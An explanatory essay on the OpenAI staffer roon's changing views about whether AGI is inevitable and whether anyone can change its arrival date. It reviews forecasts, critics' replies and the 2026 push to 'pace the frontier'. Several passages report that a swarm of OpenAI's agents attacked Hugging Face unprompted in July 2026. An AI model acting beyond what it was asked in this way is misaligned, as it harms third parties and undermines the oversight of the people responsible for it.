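# roon on whether AGI is inevitable and whether its timeline can be changed

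## What did roon say about the arrival of AGI?

roon is the pseudonym of a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @tszzl, to an audience in the hundreds of thousands. In late 2021, according to the introduction to Doom Debates' *Roon vs. Liron* (2024), he invented "shape rotator" and "wordcel", half-joking names for people with mathematical and with verbal gifts, and the tech industry took them up. His larger subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that matches or exceeds most people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and some of his own disagreements turn on which one is in play. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a "timeline". The companies that train the most capable models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them, are "frontier labs", so roon comments on a race while working for one of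 the runners. He says that he speaks only for himself.

In late February 2024, roon wrote that almost nothing had to change for AGI to arrive, and that worrying about the date was pointless. Many anonymous accounts post similar things, but roon got long replies from people who think AI may cause human extinction, partly because of his job and partly because they respect him. In *Read the Roon*, a newsletter post from the following week, Zvi Mowshowitz described him as one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on AI risk, someone who engages with the questions instead of denying them. roon acknowledged the danger in a December 2024 debate, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty*, saying it would be "logically incoherent" to expect a technology to change everything and pose no existential risk.

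### The forecast of 2022

Well before those posts, the technology magazine Return asked six contributors to name the year by which, with 50% confidence, a machine would "match or exceed most humans in every learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain". In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, roon answered 2027 "for the digital world" and 2037 "for the real world". He phrased 2027 as a flat prediction, but given the question, it is most naturally read as the year by which he thought digital AGI was as likely as not.

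Blaze Media's online copy of his answer has no date, but another contributor supplies one. Brewer, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, replied to the same two questions, and the same text appears elsewhere as Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), with a note that he wrote it for the Fall 2022 edition. roon's own arithmetic fits: he put the real-world milestone "perhaps 15 years" off, and fifteen years before 2037 is 2022. So the forecast comes from about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, when 2027 was an aggressive guess. (Brewer said 2025, on the strength of "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting", Metaculus being a site that pools many people's forecasts.)

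roon gave a mechanism as well as a date. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and they get steadily better at it as their makers add size and data. The improvements are not all alike. Early in training, a large gain may mean only that the model has picked up the idea of sentiment. Late in training, a small gain may mean that it has worked out quantitative reasoning, because few passages in the training text involve mathematics and getting them right barely moves the average. roon called these jumps "phase transitions". He expected one within five to ten years, deep in the training of some giant model, that would make it nearly unbeatable at reasoning with symbols.

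He expected AI to need an extra decade to master physical skills. Reading about tennis does not teach a muscle to serve at 150 miles an hour, and a falcon with a small brain can dive on moving prey because a billion years of evolution supplied the data. He hoped that a strong language model could write a learning algorithm that needed far less data than language models do, but he allowed the extra decade because this step was less clear to him. He thought the whole forecast was most likely to fail if developers ran out of useful text on the internet and could not generate more, in which case "all bets are off".

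He also complained that the standard for AGI keeps changing. He said almost any large language model could already match the median person at translating English into French, but people had come to want models that beat 99% of humans at everything. The editors had asked only about "most humans", a much lower standard, so anyone judging his 2027 forecast has to choose which standard to use.

In his 2022 answer, roon didn't discuss control, say that AGI was unstoppable, or tell anyone to stop worrying about it. The fatalist in that survey was Brewer, who wrote that there was very little any of us could do. roon predicted that whoever held the best models would gain a compounding lead, partly because the smartest models would suggest ways to improve themselves. That prediction is in slight tension with his later view that it hardly matters who drops out.

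### Possible futures, 2023

On 9 November 2023 roon was a guest on Jim O'Shaughnessy's podcast, Infinite Loops (2023). The episode's topics include "Why AGI is Possible" and eight numbered "AGI Futures", a phrase that is also the title of an essay by roon. The futures' names are joking references. "Balrog Awakened" is named after the monster that Tolkien's dwarves disturb by digging too deep. "The Tragedy of Taiwan" refers to Taiwan's role in making most of the world's advanced chips. "CEV Super Intelligence" refers to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly.

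The list includes eight futures, some of them plainly disasters, so it leaves open what AGI will do. Someone who considers all eight possible could still be quite sure that AGI is coming. But "possible" is a much weaker word than "certain", and roon didn't express certainty until three months later.

### The posts of February 2024

In the post that started the argument, roon wrote that "things are accelerating" and that, in his opinion, "pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve agi." He called worrying about timelines "idle anxiety, outside your control." He said readers should instead be anxious about "stupid mortal things," such as whether their parents hated them or their wives loved them.

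In a follow-up, roon said that his job at OpenAI should make the message even clearer. He wrote that AGI "would still happen" even if he, "half my colleagues" and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, all dropped dead. He then drew the conclusion that annoyed people most: "If I don't feel any control everyone else certainly shouldn't."

In these posts, roon did not use the word "inevitable". Mowshowitz used it in his summary, which said roon had declared AGI inevitable and unstoppable, so you might as well spend your final days with your loved ones. The campaign group PauseAI also used the word, to deny that AGI is inevitable. Mowshowitz's summary is fair to roon's follow-up but rather unfair to the first post, which includes the qualifiers "pretty much" and "imo" and doesn't mention final days. After people complained, roon described his post more mildly still, saying it was about how it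 is better to be anxious about things in your control.

Much of this survives only because other people copied it before roon deleted it. He says he deletes posts when the risk of miscommunication is high, not because they contain secrets, and that taking screenshots of them is antisocial. Tolga Bilge, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, noted that the reply he was answering was already gone; from his description, it was probably the one about dropping dead. The copies can also contain errors. A reader complained beneath the newsletter post that Mowshowitz had left out the word "half", which changes the meaning considerably. The word is there now, presumably because he corrected it.

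The date of roon's posts also has to be inferred. Mowshowitz placed the first one "last week", and a commenter on his piece mentioned OpenAI's published response to Elon Musk's lawsuit as that day's news. OpenAI published that response in early March 2024, which puts roon's posts at the end of February.

### "Very near", and then the takeoff

By December 2024, roon's forecast had shortened. When Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, asked him when AGI was coming, he said, "I think AGI is very near," so near that people now had to quibble about definitions. Shapira proposed defining AGI as a single AI agent that can outcompete most humans at most economic activities. roon objected that much economic activity is physical and robots were not close to ready. He thought one could plausibly argue that existing models were already generally intelligent on a looser definition, since they were, for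 example, better than he was at mathematics.

When asked how long robots would take, he said in passing that "something very close to general robotics" was probably two to three years off. That means 2026 or 2027, about a decade sooner than the 2037 he had given Return. The two milestones may not be identical, but that is a big change in two years.

In the same conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, he said he did not think a global pause on AI development was possible unless some massively bad event changed what governments would consider. He said "it's too late" even if the pause movement had total influence over every company in the Bay Area. He also thought an agreed monitoring framework could fairly easily reduce the chance of disaster by some percentage points. His position on pausing had changed a great deal by 2026.

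There is little evidence of what roon said about AGI's arrival in 2025. The best source is *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's plan to automate its own research. It includes an image of a post in which, according to the caption, roon links Codex to "the takeoff". Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, first released in May 2025, which writes and runs software with little supervision. "Takeoff" usually means a period when AI progress speeds up sharply, typically because AI systems do more of the research. prinz offers the post as evidence that OpenAI insiders doubted Codex until a much stronger version arrived with GPT-5 that August. The caption is weak evidence, and at most it suggests that roon had moved from saying AGI was near to saying that the final acceleration had begun.

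### Four claims in a few sentences

The February posts run together several ideas that people tend to accept or reject as a lump:

1. Present methods are enough to reach AGI.
2. AGI will come whoever drops out.
3. Nobody controls when it comes.
4. Worrying about the date is therefore idle.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

Even if present methods are enough to reach AGI, the work might not survive the loss of the people doing it. By 1972 NASA had a method for landing people on the Moon that had failed only once, but the United States stopped paying for it, and nobody landed there for the next fifty years. PauseAI's reply to roon made much the same point, that AGI takes more than knowing how to build it, and listed the very expensive engineers and the chip supply chain that it also requires.

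You can read roon's claim that AGI would still arrive without "half my colleagues" in two ways. Bilge took him to mean that if OpenAI stopped, a less responsible company would take its place and the money would follow. The reader who missed the word "half" took him to mean that OpenAI is already so close that the remaining half would finish the job. On Bilge's reading, shutting OpenAI down would change who gets to AGI first, and only an agreement that binds every lab could stop it. On the other reading, rivals hardly matter, and shutting down the whole of OpenAI might matter quite a lot.

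The wording suggests he meant that AGI was near. If his point had been about competitors, he would have had no reason to limit the loss to half his colleagues, and his earlier post was about things already being on course. But ten months later he said that stopping every Bay Area company would come too late, which only makes sense if somebody elsewhere would carry on. So by the end of 2024 he seems to have also believed that rivals would continue the work, whatever he meant in February.

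Even if AGI will come whoever drops out, somebody could still change the date. roon wrote that AGI would "still happen", but he did not say it would happen on schedule. If the leading lab vanished and the runner-up were a year behind, AGI would arrive about a year late. The same reader, who thought roon "basically right", allowed for a delay of several months or even a few years. roon infers that nobody has control from not feeling any himself, which is weak evidence about Altman and even weaker evidence about a government.

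Even if nobody can change when AGI arrives, worrying about it may still be useful, because worry can prompt people to prepare or to influence decisions other than timing. roon told Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and had written the fiercest of the replies, that he had gone to OpenAI's leadership and tried to exert influence when the deployment of a model worried him. He added that he had been wrong to worry each time.

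His answer to Leahy also narrowed his claim. "You, Connor, are obviously not powerless," he wrote, and he said the same of Leahy's students, adding that they should all do what they could for their cause. He rejected the label "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, the movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He now said that most people had no insight into whether AGI would bring ruin and did themselves no good by dwelling on it. He never said that Leahy could delay AGI. Within about a week, though, his claim that "everyone else certainly shouldn't" feel any control had become advice for most people.

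## Did anything new have to be invented first?

When roon wrote that "pretty much nothing needs to change course", he was claiming that the labs would reach AGI if they carried on with their research as they were in early 2024. Forecasters were debating that thesis before he posted and continued afterwards, most of them without naming him.

The claim could mean that bigger versions of GPT-4 would be enough to reach AGI, with nothing new to invent. It could also mean that the labs' ordinary research would reach AGI, including whatever they invented along the way. The second reading is much easier to defend but also much harder to prove wrong.

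### What forecasters expected in 2023

Three months before roon's posts, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch compared forecasts in a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. They asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Kokotajlo thought the labs mainly had to train existing models to act as agents on long tasks. Cotra was less sure that skill at short tasks would carry over to long ones. Erdil expected obstacles that nobody had listed yet, and slower growth in computing power.

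Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, were far more sceptical, although Sanders worked at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They listed ten things that had to happen, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities together.

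| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
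| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The obvious objection is that a long enough chain of steps makes anything look unlikely. Giving all ten steps 80% produces a total of only 11%, and the steps have to average about 93% to reach even odds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said it would be unfair only if they had overlooked other routes to AGI or failed to adjust each number for the success of the earlier steps. They thought they had done neither, because they had kept the steps generic and had assumed, for example, that a world on the way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than ours does.

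I think that is a decent answer on the logic, but the inputs are a problem. The 16% lowers the result more than any other number, and it depends on how much computation a brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, commenting on a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, guessed that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. Spread over thirty years, that is about 3 × 10^14 per second, roughly a million times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's figure has little reason to expect running costs to be the main barrier.

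Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also define AGI much more strictly than roon does. Their definition requires it to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and they said that even a superhuman AGI would not count if it were too expensive. Only the first two rows are about missing ideas, and their combined probability is 24%. Their statement about the algorithms, "no one knows how to do it", does contradict roon.

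### What the models seemed to lack

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with his fellow researcher Abram Demski, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that we still lack many of them. He said that evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, which selected designs by how well the resulting creatures coped with their lives. He thought humans had discovered only a few, and he was not impressed by those.

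He did not think the models' performance was strong evidence that they contain the missing ideas, because they did badly on truly novel tasks and needed vastly more data than people do. He argued that a human who knew everything a model knows could do far more with it. He also pointed out that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas language models learn from what people have already written. He was most annoyed by the inference that because AI keeps mastering new tasks, it will soon master creative ones, and he asked what justifies that induction. Still, he concluded only that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely.

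Demski, who put the chance of runaway self-improving AI by 2029 at about 50%, had argued that models had progressed from elementary-school to graduate-level writing and were unlikely to stop at the human level by coincidence. Tsvi replied that stopping there would not be a coincidence, because the training data comes from humans. Demski accepted that this refuted the argument as he had stated it.

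Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, wrote in a June 2025 essay that language models don't improve with practice as an employee does. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his show. He compared training them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. A model may learn his taste during a session, but it loses that when the session ends. He thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds to AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to AI learning on the job as well as a human by 2032.

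Kokotajlo replied that he disagreed mainly about the 2032 date. He said AI would first automate coding, then AI research, and the automated researchers would solve on-the-job learning within months. Greenblatt likewise expected AI to automate AI research fully before it matched the best humans at learning from little data. On this view, roon's thesis can hold even if a necessary idea is still missing, provided that existing methods produce an AI able to find it.

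### Reasoning, agents and the same course

The labs did add a training method. In September 2024, seven months after roon's posts, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that works. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers train it further on the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers.

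Demski called this one of two "pivots" in language models, the other being ChatGPT's training on human ratings in 2022. Each raised the limit on how good a model's answers can get. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings lets it improve for as long as people can tell better answers from worse. Automatic checking removes the need for a human judge on any problem with a checkable answer, and the model produces its own training material. roon had named a shortage of training text as the main risk to his 2022 forecast, and reasoning training reduces that risk.

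Whether o1 was a change of course depends on what roon meant. If he meant that nobody had to invent anything, o1 is evidence against his claim. But the new method used the same kind of neural network, which the same labs had trained on internet text as before. roon may also have known in February what his employer would release in September, in which case o1 was already part of the course he had in mind.

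The pace of progress didn't jump either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked at AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. In 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days, roughly 50% faster, but he saw no very large jumps despite a great expansion of reinforcement learning. Benjamin Todd had predicted in March 2025 that bigger models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for running agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reported that all four had done so up to then.

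Todd's results also count against most of the sceptics. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts on his panel, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward) was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A year or so earlier, Demski had complained that whenever he asked a model to prove something new, the proof contained a basic logical error.

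So "poor performance on truly novel tasks" is no longer a safe premise, at least in mathematics. Tsvi could still reply that proofs are unusually easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports him. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, the time horizon is around 20 times longer than on the standard tests, while Greenblatt had expected it to be about 4 times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on the standard tests. AI has improved most where automatic checking works best, as one would expect if the new training explains most of the gain.

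Agents now run for long stretches inside the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. The best candidate for something still missing is the ability to learn on the job, which Patel complains that models lack. The figures on agents don't test this directly.

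### Forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a takeoff in 2027, the same year roon forecast. But roon had been asked for the year by which the odds were even. For Kokotajlo and his coauthors, 2027 was the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.

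The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) explained that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one.

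These dates depended heavily on how the modellers extended the time-horizon curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the group's 33 parameters could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put most weight on a different measure, "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. Overall, the group's timelines got slightly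 shorter.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress, which means a company would then do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones.

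That is a big shift to base mainly on one report about one company. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to interpret it. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations. Most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some of the extrapolations also rely on Anthropic's own figures.

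People closer to the labs give similar dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training on human ratings behind ChatGPT. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he took OpenAI's goal as a prediction that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months, and said full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Two months later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his own forecast in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026).

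| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| roon, 2022 | AI matches most people at all digital intellectual work | 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a human does | Even odds by 2032 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Import AI, May 2026 | AI research with no humans involved | Over 60% by end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
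| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 (Christiano's estimate) | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year |

roon's 2027 now sits in the middle of the professional forecasts, some of which concern much harder milestones. He was asked about AI that matches most humans. Lifland and his colleagues are asking about AI that beats the best ones, and they give it roughly even odds by the end of the same year.

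### How much efficiency is left

These short forecasts depend on AI researchers continuing to find improvements without a matching increase in data and computing power. In June 2026 roon argued about this with Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents. Barnett holds that data and compute are the bottlenecks, so better research can speed up progress only to a limited extent. roon told him that 1,000-fold efficiency gains remain in deep learning, the neural-network methods behind all these models.

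Patel estimated that training compute grows more than fourfold a year and argued that this growth cannot continue past 2030. At fourfold a year, compute takes about five years to grow 1,000-fold, so roon's 1,000-fold gain could replace that much growth.

Whether such gains exist depends partly on how much computation the brain uses. Greenblatt expected training runs of 10^27 operations soon, about 3,000 times his guess for a human lifetime. If he is right, the brain is proof that a mind can learn with thousands of times less computation. But if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is right, a human uses 100 to 1,000 times more computation than such a training run, and the brain gives no reason to expect roon's 1,000-fold gain.

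Barnett is surely right that compute limits research to some degree, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much this matters. She assumed that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, so a lab with the same computing power needs nine times the labour to find them three times as fast. She concluded that for overall progress to double, AI must be making Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Most of the extra labour is therefore wasted for lack of computing power, but progress has still doubled. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

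roon's answer to Barnett also makes it clearer what his 2024 claim can mean. If deep learning is still a thousand times less efficient than it could be, then somebody, or some AI, has a great deal left to invent. That fits the idea that ordinary research will reach AGI, and it is hard to square with the idea that bigger versions of GPT-4 would have been enough.

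## Could anyone change when AGI arrives?

roon's remark that AGI would survive the loss of half his colleagues is a replaceability argument: if one person or lab stopped, others would do the same work anyway. It is a comfortable argument for anyone at a frontier lab, since it means that resigning would achieve nothing. On 7 March 2024, about a week after his original posts, he gave a historical example. An Oppenheimer paralysed by indecision, he wrote, would have "ceded the bomb to the Germans".

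Mowshowitz replied that the Germans never got very close to building a bomb, and that the Russians would have built one eventually whatever Oppenheimer did. Spies had passed the American design to the Soviet Union, which helped it test its first bomb in 1949, only four years after the Americans. If the Manhattan Project had stopped in 1943, somebody would probably still have built a bomb, but years later. The example supports roon's claim about whether a technology arrives, but counts against his claim about when it does.

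### The replies of 2024

Simeon, one of the critics Mowshowitz quoted, called roon's posts "BS". He said that fewer than 200 irreplaceable people worked at the forefront of AI, that OpenAI alone was more than a year ahead, and that any one of those people could single-handedly affect the timeline.

The claim about OpenAI's lead matters more than the claim about irreplaceable people. If OpenAI was a year ahead, stopping it would have delayed AGI by about a year, even if every engineer there was replaceable. It is less plausible that one person could change the timeline much. If 200 people did equal shares of the essential work, losing one would slow it by about half a percent, or two days a year. But some researchers matter far more than the average, and a person can do more than stop working. Mowshowitz thought roon himself could perhaps slow AGI meaningfully if he tried.

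PauseAI argued that AGI needs expensive engineers, complex hardware and a public that lets the companies "gamble with our future". Of these, the hardware is probably the most useful to anyone who wants to change the date. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, so a government that controls the supply could affect the timeline without persuading 200 researchers.

Tolga Bilge broadly agreed with roon about OpenAI, expecting a less responsible company to take its place if it paused. But he drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if no single lab can stop the race, governments have to solve the coordination problem for all of them. Mowshowitz likewise wrote that "collectively we absolutely have control", through regulation and legal action if necessary.

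Simeon and Bilge both rejected roon's fatalism, but only Bilge accepted his premise that one lab couldn't change when AGI arrives. Simeon thought one lab could. Who is right depends mostly on how far ahead the lab is.

### How much delay a stop would buy

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose the leading lab would reach AGI in month 36 and the runner-up is 12 months behind. "Outsiders" are developers who don't take part in any agreement among the leading labs.

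| Illustrative case | Who gets there first | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | Leader | Month 36 | None |
| Leader stops alone for 24 months | Runner-up | Month 48 | 12 months |
| The same, but the leader's staff join the runner-up and save it 5 months | Runner-up | Month 43 | 7 months |
| All leading labs stop for 24 months; outsiders are 30 months behind the leader | Leader | Month 60 | 24 months |
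| All leading labs stop for 24 months; outsiders are 18 months behind the leader | An outsider | Month 54 | 18 months |

A lab that stops alone can delay AGI by no more than its lead, however long it stays stopped. A joint stop delays AGI by the full length of the stop, minus any time by which an outsider beats the leader. In the last row, a lab outside the agreement reaches AGI first, six months before the leader would have, so the delay is 18 months instead of 24.

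AGI still happens in every row, as roon said it would, but the date moves by 7 to 24 months. The claim that AGI will still happen therefore does not imply that its date is fixed.

The example could fail in several ways. If a rival steals the leader's model, a lag of 12 months may shrink to almost nothing. It would be worse if the leader only pretended to stop and continued in secret, because AGI would still arrive in month 36 and the honest labs would have given up their chance of getting there first. Progress may also be faster after a stop than before it, because chip factories would presumably keep running and the labs would return to bigger data centres and two years of accumulated ideas. If that cut the remaining work from 36 months to 26, AGI would arrive in month 50, so a 24-month stop would have delayed it by only 14 months.

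The leading company can also change. Simeon put OpenAI more than a year ahead in early 2024. By September 2026 the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was describing Anthropic as the company winning the race. If OpenAI is now second, it could shut down tomorrow without delaying AGI, provided Anthropic kept the same pace. On those assumptions, roon's claim about his employer is truer in 2026 than when he made it.

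### From "too late" to "we must"

On 7 June 2026 roon called growing support for mutual conditional pause agreements "a good development". In these agreements, each party promises to slow or stop on stated conditions, provided the others do too. By October his X profile read "we must pace the frontier of global machine intelligence progress". "Pacing the frontier" is the 2026 phrase for deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves across all the leading labs.

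A conditional promise is meant to deal with race dynamics, the competitive pressure that makes each lab unwilling to slow down alone. A lab risks little by making one, because the promise lapses if the others refuse. The promise may be enough if every lab would rather stop together than race together but doubts that the others feel the same. If some lab would most prefer to keep going while its rivals stop, someone has to check that it has stopped.

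In his February 2024 posts, roon was writing about lone actors, including himself and his colleagues. Someone who thinks lone actors are powerless can sensibly want an agreement that binds every lab at once, as Bilge had argued to him. To that extent, roon has extended his old view rather than reversed it, and he hasn't taken back the claim that AGI is coming.

But he had gone further in 2024, when he denied that anyone else had control either and later said it was too late for a pause. His advice that "we must pace the frontier" makes sense only if people can do so, so he has changed his mind about whether anyone can affect the date.

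He explained this only briefly, saying in the June post that a mechanism for slowing down might even speed up progress where things go well. He presumably means that a government able to halt a dangerous project later has less reason to restrict harmless ones now. This makes pausing attractive to someone who wants the technology and suggests his goal hasn't changed much, but it doesn't explain why a pause that was impossible in 2024 had become feasible.

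In December 2024 roon had allowed one exception, a massively bad event that changed what governments would consider. An event that might qualify came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked to. But that was a month after roon's post, so it can't be what first changed his view. He also wasn't simply repeating his employer's position, since Sam Altman did not publicly call for pacing until September, although roon may have known what people at OpenAI were discussing.

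### Three objections to a conditional pause

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, asked roon what would trigger a pause and what would end it. This is a hard question, and the labs have not answered it well. In October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. On 30 November he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. That is a rough answer to what would end a pause, but putting it in a contract would require agreement on how to measure both intelligence and confidence.

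Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous co-founder of e/acc, objected that the work would move into secret government budgets, which would break the agreement in the example. A state could plausibly do this, since it can buy chips and pay researchers without telling shareholders. Hiding the data centres, or the disappearance of a good part of Simeon's 200 people from public life, would be harder. Jezos's objection is strongest against an agreement among companies only, particularly one that a government enforces but isn't bound by. It is weaker against a treaty under which governments inspect one another, but nobody has come close to negotiating one.

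Matthew Barnett, who had argued with roon about compute, thought a pause would gain little and do great harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a two-year delay means two more years of deaths from those diseases.

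Amodei still concluded that slowing down was worth it, because he disagrees with Barnett about how much it would gain. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks current models offer almost endless insight into how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of studying them, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit of a delay therefore depends on when it comes and whether the labs use it for safety, and Barnett is right about the gain if they use it to prepare a bigger training run instead.

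### What the labs have promised

On 28 July 2026, seven weeks after roon's post, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the first signatories, and that both their companies had officially endorsed the letter. By 19 September it had 1,386 signatures. roon's profile echoes the letter's title, but that is not evidence that he signed it.

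The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI research, so that the option would exist later. They did not ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that the world lacks such tools today, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They gave this pressure as a reason to act; roon had made the same observation about lone actors in 2024. In personal comments, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

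Earlier in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. In September Amodei published an essay calling on the labs to slow down. He gave two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He proposed three steps:

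1. Each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman posted a reply the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised that OpenAI would take on evaluators too.

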